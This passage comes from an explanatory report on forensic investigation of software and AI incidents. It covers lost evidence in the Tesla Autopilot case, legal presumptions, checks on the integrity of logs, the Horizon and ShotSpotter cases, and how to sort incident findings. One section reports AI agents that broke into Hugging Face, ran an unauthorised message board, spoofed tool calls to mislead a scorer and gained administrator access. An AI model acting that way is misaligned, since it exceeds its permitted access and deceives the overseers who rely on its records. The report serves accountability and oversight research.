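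Both sides claimed the recovered data helped them. The video the plaintiffs' side made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs stressed that the car planned a path straight through where the couple stood and never warned McGee that the road was ending. Electrek adds that the car's map marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, which stayed on. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told jurors the data were "amazingly helpful" because they showed that an attentive driver could have reacted. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the detection came from a background mode that gathered data and could not brake. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee's hands were on the wheel.

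Smith called the company "clumsy" and blamed a "perfect storm" of unlikely events. The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the server copy, and a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. If that person removed the file's index entry but not the data, that would explain why Tesla's search failed and why the snapshot survived. It would not show whether the person meant to hide evidence or was doing routine database cleanup.

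Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy them. She described a "negligent failure" and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. She refused the plaintiffs' requests to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat Autopilot as defective without a trial, partly because they now had the data and the trial was three months away. Tesla later overstated this ruling in a motion claiming that the court "found" there was no cover-up, when Bloom had found only that the plaintiffs had not proved one.

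In August 2025 the jury returned a verdict of $243 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this consisted of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blames the data dispute for much of the verdict and complains in its motion that three witnesses testified about nothing else. Tesla also says Bloom ruled that the data evidence could not support punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not on the jury, so this is only her impression, but the dispute is unlikely to have helped Tesla.

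In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July, business groups supporting Tesla filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The brief challenges the verdict under Florida product law and the size of the punitive award, but does not list the handling of the data among its issues. The Chamber's page on the case lists the appeal as pending.

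In a separate Florida lawsuit, a judge took a harsher view of Tesla, finding in an October 2025 order that it had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two discovery orders from 2023 (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of testing documents four days before the sanctions hearing. The ruling is a reason to check Tesla's future statements about missing records carefully, but it does not prove what happened to the Key Largo snapshot.

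The plaintiffs succeeded because they didn't rely on Tesla's search. A company that searches only its index will miss any file the index omits, so an outsider should ask how the company searched as well as what it found. The device that sent the data may hold confirmation that the data arrived, and an expert should copy the device's storage before anyone switches it on.

### What a US court can do about lost data

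Because the snapshot turned up, Bloom applied the rule on disobeying discovery orders. When electronic records have gone for good, US federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022) sets out, the rule applies only if a party should have preserved the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. The court then has two levels of response:

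- If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm. The judge could, for example, let the other side tell the jury about the loss.
- If the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or end the case.

Even gross carelessness is not enough for the second level. If the snapshot had been lost completely and Bloom had still found only negligence, she could not have told the jury to assume that it showed a defect. The rule also applies to claimants. In the Arizona case, the employee suing GoDaddy was the one accused of losing evidence.

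People rarely record an intent to destroy evidence, so judges usually infer it from conduct, including when a deletion happened and what it removed. A deletion is hard to explain innocently if it happens the day after a lawyer's letter or removes only one engineer's messages. AllRide's adoption of disappearing messages during its lawsuit counted heavily against it because of the timing.

Rule 37(e) is little help against a product like Draft One. It penalises the loss of information that a party had a duty to keep, so a company that has no such duty when its software discards a draft has not broken the rule. Closing that gap requires a law, such as SB 524, that makes keeping the record mandatory.

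### The presumptions in EU law

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes a different approach. Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lets the court presume some of what the claimant has to prove. The court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court has ordered it to.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
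- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

None of these depends on the defendant's intentions. The directive's preamble cites a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation as an example of a broken requirement. A company that leaves out a compulsory log could therefore face a presumption that its product is defective.

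The court also presumes that the defect caused the harm if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. Even after receiving the evidence, a claimant may find the case excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both, if the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely. This rule may matter a great deal for machine learning, where even a complete set of logs can leave the cause of an error unclear. Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions.

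The duty to disclose covers evidence that the defendant has at its disposal, so a company could argue that it has not failed to disclose a log that no longer exists. National courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument. If they accept it without asking why the log no longer exists, a company that deletes its records early will be better off than one that keeps them.

Companies object that presumptions are unfair to firms whose records are missing for innocent reasons. A small firm whose storage failed, or that erased a conversation at the user's request, could lose a case even though its product was sound. It might also struggle to rebut the presumption, since the missing log may have been its best defence.

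The usual reply is that someone has to bear the risk of a missing record, and the company can reduce that risk much more cheaply than the person it harmed. The company chose what to log and could have paid for a backup. It can often rebut the presumption without the log, by testing the same version of the product or using a supplier's records. This argument is persuasive where a company lost records through its own neglect. It is much weaker where privacy law required the deletion, and a court that held such a deletion against a company would push companies to keep everything.

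### How much a missing record proves

Whatever the law presumes, an investigator still has to decide how much a gap in the records should change their view of what happened. That depends on how much more likely a record was to be lost if it was damaging than if it was harmless.

Suppose that the bank can't produce the log of the conversation of 10 March. Before learning this, an investigator thought the odds were 1 to 4 that the log would damage the bank's case, a probability of 20 per cent. Harmless logs go missing 1 per cent of the time through faults and accidents. Damaging ones go missing 20 per cent of the time, because somebody may also delete them on purpose. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates:

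(1 ÷ 4) × (20% ÷ 1%) = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1 that the log was damaging, a probability of about 83 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 500 banks in this position, 100 would have damaging logs, and 20 of those banks would lose them. The other 400 would have harmless logs, and 4 would lose them. So 20 of the 24 missing logs would be damaging.

Now suppose the bank deletes every log after 30 days and nobody asked for this one until June. By then every log from March was gone, whatever it contained. The ratio is 100 per cent to 100 per cent, so the odds stay at 1 to 4, and the loss is almost no evidence of what the log contained.

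Real cases usually fall between these extremes, and the result is sensitive to the rates.

| Harmless logs lost | Damaging logs lost | New odds that the log was damaging | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 1% | 5% | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| 10% | 20% | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 4 | 20% |

An investigator can often measure the rate at which harmless logs go missing by checking how many other conversations from the same day are missing. If the bank has lost 3 out of 300, the rate is about 1 per cent. If it has lost 150, a disk failure is a better explanation than deliberate deletion by an employee. The rate for damaging logs is mostly guesswork, because statistics leave out people who destroy evidence without being caught. It is therefore better to try several values than to rely on one.

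The 30-day rule protects the bank only if it applied to every log and nobody interfered with it. The investigator should ask when the bank adopted the rule, whether the deletion job ran on schedule, and whether anyone exempted some logs but not this one. If the bank received the customer's letter while the log still existed and forgot to suspend the job, it breached its duty to preserve the log. But the job would have deleted a harmless log too, so the breach is evidence of carelessness and only weak evidence of what was in the conversation. It would be stronger evidence if someone at the bank had read the log and then decided to let the deletion go ahead.

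## Checking whether a log is genuine and complete

Suppose the bank still has its log for 10 March and gives the customer's expert a file of entries. The expert has to establish whether these are the entries the software wrote, and whether any are missing. The bank could remove the two most damaging replies and every remaining entry would still be genuine. If the bank gave an outside party the hashes of a chained log, the expert can start by checking the file against them. Many logs have no such protection, and a chain does not cover events that the software failed to record.

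### Six checks, in order

The expert starts by listing every account that could add, change or delete log entries in March. The list comes from the server itself because a written policy may be out of date. It might include the logging software, database administrators, a supplier's support staff and, if the AI system is an agent, the system itself. If the engineer who released version 14 could also edit the log, the expert can't use the log to clear the engineer unless it matches a record the engineer couldn't change. Having access doesn't show that the engineer edited the log.

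The next step is to make a copy that nobody will work on. A forensic copy reproduces the storage exactly, including deleted material that an ordinary export leaves out. An expert recovered Tesla's crash data from such a copy. If the log is in a cloud service, there may be no disk to copy, so the expert takes a snapshot of the database and the service's record of what administrators did. Whoever makes the copy computes its hash and starts a dated list of everyone who handles it. A gap in that list usually suggests carelessness, but it lets the bank argue that any alteration happened after it handed over the data. The copy's date also matters, because a copy made in June shows only what the log contained in June.

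The expert then looks for gaps. The reply to the customer is event 884213, so the file should also contain 884212 and 884214. A missing number suggests a deletion, but many databases number an entry before saving it and skip that number if the save fails. Failed saves leave small gaps throughout the log, so they are a poor explanation if the only gap in a month falls in this conversation. Unbroken numbering doesn't prove the log is complete, because someone can delete entries and renumber the rest.

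Timestamps can reveal problems that entry numbers don't. A half-hour gap on a weekday afternoon suggests an outage, a lost batch of entries or a deletion, and the bank's outage reports should help to show which. Hundreds of entries with the same timestamp suggest that someone loaded them in bulk, perhaps from a backup. Timestamps that go backwards often mean only that two servers' clocks were out of sync.

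The fourth check compares the log with records that the bank doesn't control, and it has to look for entries missing from either side. If the model's provider has a request that the bank's log lacks, the log is probably incomplete. If the bank's log has a reply with no matching request in the provider's records, someone may have invented it, or the assistant may have reused a stored reply without calling the model.

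The provider's bill can also help check a log, because providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The logged reply, "The two-year tracker is the best fit for you", is nine words, or roughly a dozen tokens. If the provider charged for 300, someone may have shortened the reply afterwards, or the model may have produced hidden reasoning, which providers also charge for. The customer's screenshot is another outside record, but screenshots are easy to edit, so if it conflicts with the log, either could be false.

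Fifth, the expert asks whether each entry was technically possible. In the log, the affordability calculator returned a maximum loan of 171,000 on an income of 38,000, which is four and a half times income. If the bank had used a multiple of four until April, the calculator would have returned 152,000 on 10 March, so the entry couldn't be what the software wrote that day. An entry that referred to a catalogue revision the bank published two days after the conversation would raise the same suspicion. A wrong clock or a mislabelled version can also produce an impossible entry, so the expert should look for the same error in entries that nobody had a reason to change.

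Finally, the expert asks who chose the extract and how. If the bank had searched its log for the word "recommend", it would have missed the reply of 10 March, which used the words "best fit". The bank should supply the search it ran, the number of matches and the reasons for leaving anything out. It should also swear that the result is complete, as Alabama required of OpenAI. If the bank won't explain its choice, the extract is still evidence of the conversations it contains, but not of how common they were.

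### The Hugging Face transcripts

Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face used several of these checks on a very large record that AI agents had partly falsified. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of an unauthorised message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and each transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning.

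For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way can show how an attack developed, but they are a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. After the team pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI invited it back and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, this time found by searching for any agent that had used the board.

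The team then checked the board against the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action in the transcripts that had written each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. With a sample of 100, even if every message had matched, up to about 3 per cent of the messages could have come from agents not in the transcripts, or roughly 1,900 of the 63,000 messages that were not files. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. The team estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of activity on the board overall.

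METR found clear evidence of "spoofed" tool calls in at least 96 transcripts of AI agents attempting hacking tasks, some of them impossible. In a spoofed call, the transcript showed one command but the agent had arranged for another to run. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so some looked for ways to make them misleading.

The figure of roughly 7 per cent comes from those 96 transcripts, each of which contained at least some falsified tool calls. The share of individual entries that were false must have been far smaller, because the falsifications METR found were small tests and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The figure also does not describe OpenAI's agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments and the transcripts came mainly from those that had found the message board. The true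 number of affected transcripts is probably higher than 96, because the automated search missed some known cases, including falsification by the agent that founded the board.

An AI system can corrupt the log of its own actions, although the cases METR found were easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print something else, and it finished immediately even though it included a pause. The agents also showed little sign of trying to alter their recorded reasoning, and some described their aims in it.

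METR could not exclude a larger deception that left no visible sign, but thought it unlikely. Such a deception would have needed much better techniques than the tests METR saw, and METR would have expected to find cases in between. This argument is reasonable for the week METR studied but weaker for the days that followed, when, according to OpenAI, agents broke further into its systems. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held it. METR found no successful deletion or edit of a message, but it had no transcripts from those later days and could not rule one out.

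The transcripts could be checked against Hugging Face's own records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. Hugging Face also said it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agents expected to find the benchmark's solutions on its platform. METR, which had the reasoning traces, concluded instead that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gave this as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30, but the team didn't have time to check the classification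 in detail. Hugging Face's logs are good evidence of what reached its servers, but its explanation of the agents' motive was a guess.

### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation.

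OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, the investigators could publish a statement at the top about whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. They stated that it had not. Similar statements would be useful in other investigations, because readers learn whether something important is missing even when they can't learn what it is.

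METR had urged companies in July to let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into serious incidents. The Decoder summarises the access that METR considers necessary, and the table compares that with the access the team had at OpenAI.

| Access for a full inquiry | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to see whether the behaviour recurs | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
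| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For deeper inquiries, removing parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the unreleased model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This prevented the most direct test of whether the behaviour would recur, though it may be sensible security. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and regards shorter ones as a way to establish basic facts sooner.

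Another weakness was that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, because three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. It made errors, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it often accepted an agent's own view of its conduct. When one agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's write-up did not make the deception clear. METR noticed no lies from Sol but was not confident that it would have caught them. It would be a sensible precaution to repeat part of the analysis with a different developer's model, which would be less likely to have the same biases.

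Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about these terms on 9 September, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated them and supplied data for only one week (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked whether OpenAI had refused any request from METR or Redwood, and whether both organizations had seen all the prompt logs for the operation. He also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI agents that had been using it for weeks.

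The German posts don't necessarily contradict METR's findings, which covered a limited period and mainly one message board. METR had reported that agents communicated elsewhere. But the posts show how easily a reader could mistake a record that is nearly complete for one board in one week for one that is nearly complete overall. Blumenthal is promoting a bill that would require independent audits, so he has a political interest in showing that voluntary access is inadequate.

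METR describes its access more favourably, praising OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data on request. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admitted that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. Common Dreams quotes two experts who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. Such a body would still face the technical problem of incomplete transcripts, but the company under investigation would no longer decide which week to examine.

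In his letter, Blumenthal says OpenAI disclosed that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable", and he asks whether changes to its design will affect records of what agents do and why. Much of what METR learned about motive came from reasoning written in words. If future models do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read, investigators will depend more on logs of actions, the part of the transcripts that the agents in July had learned to falsify.

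### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office won convictions with computer records that the defendants had no proper chance to challenge. From 1999 it equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted about 700 people itself between 1999 and 2015, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to much of the evidence that could have shown a fault in Horizon.

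Many of these cases would have gone differently if someone had found out who could write to the records. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in a civil case that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the "Known Error Log" in which Fujitsu recorded the system's faults.

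Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, before her trial in 2010. She was convicted and went to prison while pregnant. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others. Those prosecutions had depended on Horizon being reliable, but the Post Office had not properly investigated whether it was, and had not disclosed what it knew. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

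A change in the law of evidence made Horizon harder to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The repeal had a good reason, since prosecutors use data from phones, tills and databases all the time, and proving that each one worked would usually waste the court's time. But a defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and can't ask for that evidence without knowing about the fault.

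The presumption suits AI systems badly. A language model can give a false answer while every part of it works as its engineers built it, so being "in order" is weak evidence that its output is true. In the mortgage case, a court could reasonably presume that the server's clock was right on 10 March, but it would have much less reason to presume that the assistant's advice was sound or that an automatic "no recommendation made" label was correct.

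In 2021 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a party relying on a computer record would first disclose known faults, relevant audits and evidence of how it managed errors and changes. The court would require fuller proof of reliability only if that material raised doubts. Disclosure would take little extra work for a competent operator, who already keeps such records, and the rule would have led to the disclosure of Fujitsu's error log. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested focusing on software-generated evidence and leaving out material such as text messages and digital photographs. The call for evidence did not itself change the law.

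### When people change the machine's answer

Horizon's users could not see who had changed the accounts. Disputes over ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system used by US police, concern changes that the company's staff make as part of their job. Microphones pick up a loud noise, software estimates where it came from and labels it, and an employee listens to the recording and can overrule the label. The company, now called SoundThinking, may later prepare a more detailed report for a court.

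In Chicago, Michael Williams spent almost a year in jail on a murder charge that relied partly on ShotSpotter. According to his lawyers, the software labelled the noise a firework before an employee changed the label to a gunshot. They said a later report moved the location about a mile, close to where a camera had recorded his car. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence, and in July 2021 a judge dismissed the case at their request because the remaining evidence was insufficient.

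The company denies altering evidence to help the police. It says that an employee's review is a normal step, completed soon after the noise, and that the location never changed. It says the first alert gave the street address of a large park, while the later report used the same coordinates but named the nearest junction. Comparing the coordinates stored with the first alert to those in the later report would test that explanation.

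A case in Rochester, New York, is harder to explain as routine review. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that the software had attributed the sounds to a helicopter. After the police contacted the company, an employee found four gunshots, then a fifth when the police asked for another search. Prosecutors used this evidence against Silvon Simmons, whom an officer had shot. The jury acquitted him of attempted murder, and a judge later overturned his conviction for possessing a gun.

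Human correction can make a record more accurate, since a trained reviewer with more time may hear what the software missed. The correction's value as evidence depends on what the reviewer already knew. A reviewer who changes a label within a minute, before anyone has a suspect, has little opportunity to favour one side, but one who changes it after a call from the police may be influenced by what the police hope to find. The log should therefore keep the software's original label beside the correction, along with the reviewer's name, the time, the reason and the name of anyone who asked for the change.

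### Getting a log admitted in a US court

A log that passes these checks may still be inadmissible. In a US federal court, the party offering it must satisfy several rules of evidence, some of which the other side can use to challenge it.

| Issue | Federal rule | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 901 | Enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims |
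| Authentication without a live witness | 902(11), (13) and (14) | A qualified person's certificate, with notice to the other side; 902(14) covers copies verified by methods such as a hash |
| Business records | 803(6) | A routine record, made at or near the time as a regular practice, unless the other side shows that it is untrustworthy |
| Incomplete extracts | 106 | The other side may introduce any other part that fairness requires the court to consider at the same time |

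Authentication requires little proof, and even an inaccurate log can be authenticated. If the customer offers the bank's log, an engineer's testimony that the file came from the bank's server may be enough. A party can also authenticate evidence under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system "produces an accurate result".

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under this rule. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in only two of them. Thirteen mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, which suggests that courts usually have an alternative. The search covered only opinions on commercial research platforms, so it provides little information about the many cases in which nobody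 disputes a log. In one of the 19, a court rejected certificates for data on a delivery truck's movements because they did not address the system's accuracy. A bank that certifies its own log should therefore describe how the software captures entries, what tests it has passed, and where the file came from.

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that what it asserts is true. The business-records rule is an exception. Many courts hold that readings a machine generates by itself are not hearsay, because no person made a statement, so the rule matters more for approvals and incident notes, which people write. If the bank wants to use its own approval of 1 February, it has to show that recording approvals was a regular practice. An explanation of version 14 that staff wrote in June, after the customer threatened to sue, would probably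 not qualify, because they would have written it with a lawsuit in mind. The customer has an easier task, since a company's own statements are generally not hearsay when its opponent offers them.

None of these rules was written for a machine that reaches conclusions. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, but nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Rule 702 requires human experts to show that their methods are reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply if a party presents an AI result through a certificate or through a witness who only ran the system.

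The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close that gap. The first version applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Most commenters thought this term was too broad. Some said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

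In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it for further study. The new draft covers only "a product of artificial intelligence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result.

Under that wording, most of the mortgage log would fall outside Rule 707. Ordinary software records the time of a reply and the version of a prompt, and stating those facts doesn't require an expert's opinion. But the advice filter's score of 0.41 is a model's estimate of whether the reply amounted to advice. If the bank offered that score to prove that the assistant had made no recommendation, the draft rule could require an expert to defend the filter. A ShotSpotter label offered without an expert could face the same requirement.

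The committee is also considering a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, realistic fabrications made with AI. A party alleging that an item is a deepfake would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The rule could matter for logs as well as videos, since a language model can write a convincing transcript of a conversation that never happened.

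Neither draft is close to becoming law. Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay, because the committee would have to publish the new wording for comment again. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* shows that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the two rules are needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party who doubts an AI-generated label must challenge it under the existing rules and will need the system's test results and correction history.

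## Comparing what the system did with what was intended

An expert who has confirmed that the bank's log for 10 March is genuine knows what the assistant told the customer, but not what went wrong. The reply could have come from the design the bank approved, an unapproved change, a model that failed to follow its instructions, or a situation the designers never considered. To find out which, the expert has to compare the log with the design and with the configuration that was running at the time.

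### From records to a finding

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Build a timeline of approvals, releases, conversations and complaints. Put every time in the same time zone and note where each entry comes from, because a date from release software deserves more weight than one from memory.
2. Fix the configuration that served this user at the moment in question.
3. State the intended behaviour as a sentence that a reply could clearly break.
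4. Classify the logged behaviour against that sentence.
5. Explain any difference.

Stating the intended behaviour usually takes the most care. "The assistant should be careful with irregular incomes" is too vague to test, because almost any reply could pass. A testable version of the bank's rule would be "The assistant never tells a customer that a particular product is the best or most suitable one for them." The investigator should write this sentence from the design documents before reading the disputed reply. Otherwise, they may be tempted to word the rule to get the result they want.

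The classification needs a category for unclear cases. For example, "Most people in your position choose the tracker" pushes the customer towards the tracker without calling it the best product. Two people should classify the replies separately, without knowing which prompt was running, and the investigator should report how often they disagreed.

### Five possible findings

| Finding | What the comparison shows | Who has to answer for it first |
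|---|---|---|
| Approved conduct | The system followed the approved design, and nobody came to harm | Nobody |
| Harmful design | The system followed the approved design, and the design caused the harm | The people who approved the design |
| Unapproved deployment | The running configuration departed from the approved design | Whoever released it, and whoever ran the release controls |
| Model departure | The model broke the instructions in its configuration | Whoever tested the model and chose the safeguards, and perhaps its provider |
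| Silent design | No rule covered the situation, or the rules contradicted each other | Whoever was responsible for writing the rules |

If a company finds that the design itself was harmful, it can't easily blame an engineer or a supplier. The

 main questions are then which harms the approvers foresaw and whether anyone objected. Meta's chatbot standards would be an example if staff knowingly approved the disputed passages and the chatbots followed them. If xAI's account is right, Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025 came from an unapproved deployment. In such cases, managers may share the blame with the person who made the change, because they decided how many people could release a prompt alone.

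When a model departs from its instructions, the company using it may still be responsible, even though nobody wrote the behaviour. Developers openly admit that their models sometimes break instructions, so a company that relies only on a prompt instruction to protect customers is taking a known risk. Its responsibility depends on what its tests showed, whether a filter backed up the prompt, and what the provider had promised.

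Ezell and colleagues describe what may be a case of silent design. In September 2024, Anthropic added a line to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt instructing the model not to call news from after its training data ended unverified or a rumour. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the model had been giving users confusing answers. An investigator with only the earlier prompt could not have said that such an answer broke a rule. But if the designers should have expected the question, their failure to cover it is a fault in the design.

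More than one finding can apply to the same incident. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes from aviation. The agent's mistake comes last in the chain, and earlier decisions about its design and circumstances made that mistake possible. An investigator who concludes only that the model made a mistake has usually missed those earlier causes.

None of these findings settles legal liability. A customer will normally claim against the bank, whichever of its employees was at fault, and the EU's presumptions about defective products do not depend on what anyone intended. The findings matter more in a negligence claim, a regulator's decision on a penalty, or a dispute between the bank and its model provider over who pays.

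### The mortgage assistant

The log entry shows that the customer was using version 14 of the prompt, which included an instruction to suggest the best-fitting product. The model's reply, "The two-year tracker is the best fit for you", followed that instruction but broke the bank's rule. Version 14 departed from the design of 1 February and nobody had approved the change, so the finding is unapproved deployment.

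An approval of version 14, dated before 3 March and given by someone with authority to change the design, would overturn that finding. The reply would then be the result of a harmful design, and the main responsibility would move from the person who released the prompt to the people who approved it. Because the finding rests on the absence of an approval, the investigator should also search chats and email for one.

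Other records could change the answer too, although the log makes some of these possibilities unlikely.

| Record | What it would have to show | New finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout history | The customer was really on version 13, which stated the rule against recommending | Model departure |
| Sign-off of 1 February | "Recommend" meant starting an application for the customer, so the assistant was free to name a best fit | Harmful design |
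| A manager's message of 4 March | Someone with power over the assistant knew about version 14 and let it run | Arguably harmful design, because the bank had adopted the prompt |

The full text of version 14 also matters, because the emergency change added an instruction and the engineer may have left the old rule in place. The model would then have received contradictory instructions to suggest a product and never to recommend one. The deployment would still be unapproved, but it would be unfair to say that the model had disobeyed.

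The finding explains why the assistant recommended a product at all, but not why it chose an unsuitable one. If revision 9 of the eligibility rules was out of date, the bank supplied bad data. If the rules matched those the underwriters used, the model probably chose badly, perhaps because it treated an irregular income as a fixed one. That would be a model departure in addition to the unapproved deployment, because version 14 called for the best fit and the tracker was not the best fit.

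### How many conversations to read

A single log entry can show what happened to one customer, but estimating how often something happens requires a sample. Many people overestimate how much a sample with no problems proves.

If the assistant breaks a rule in a share *p* of its conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 per cent and 300 conversations, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An investigator who finds no violations in 300 random conversations can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately the same limit.

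The last column of the table applies that limit to the 50,000 conversations the assistant handles each day.

| Clean random conversations | Rate is probably below | Violations a day that are still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every two days |

A sample of 300 conversations has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000. In 20 million conversations, that fault would occur about 200 times. Whether this rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A fault every two days is trivial if the system misquotes a branch's opening time, but not if it gives an instruction to a suicidal teenager.

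If the sample contains violations, the investigator should report a range for the true violation rate. Three violations in a sample of 300 is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

This arithmetic assumes that every relevant conversation was equally likely to be selected. Even then, a random sample could mislead in the mortgage case. Between 5 February and 10 March, version 14 was live for 8 of 34 days. If it reached a tenth of customers, only about 7 of 300 sampled conversations would have used it. Even if none of those seven showed a violation, version 14's violation rate could still be as high as 35 per cent. The investigator should therefore sample each configuration separately, which is possible only if the log records the version.

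Other samples are biased by how they were chosen. A sample of conversations that led to complaints will exaggerate the rate, while one that leaves out deleted chats may understate it. The investigator also learns less from many conversations with a few talkative customers than from the same number with different people, because one customer tends to ask similar questions.

### When the grader is wrong

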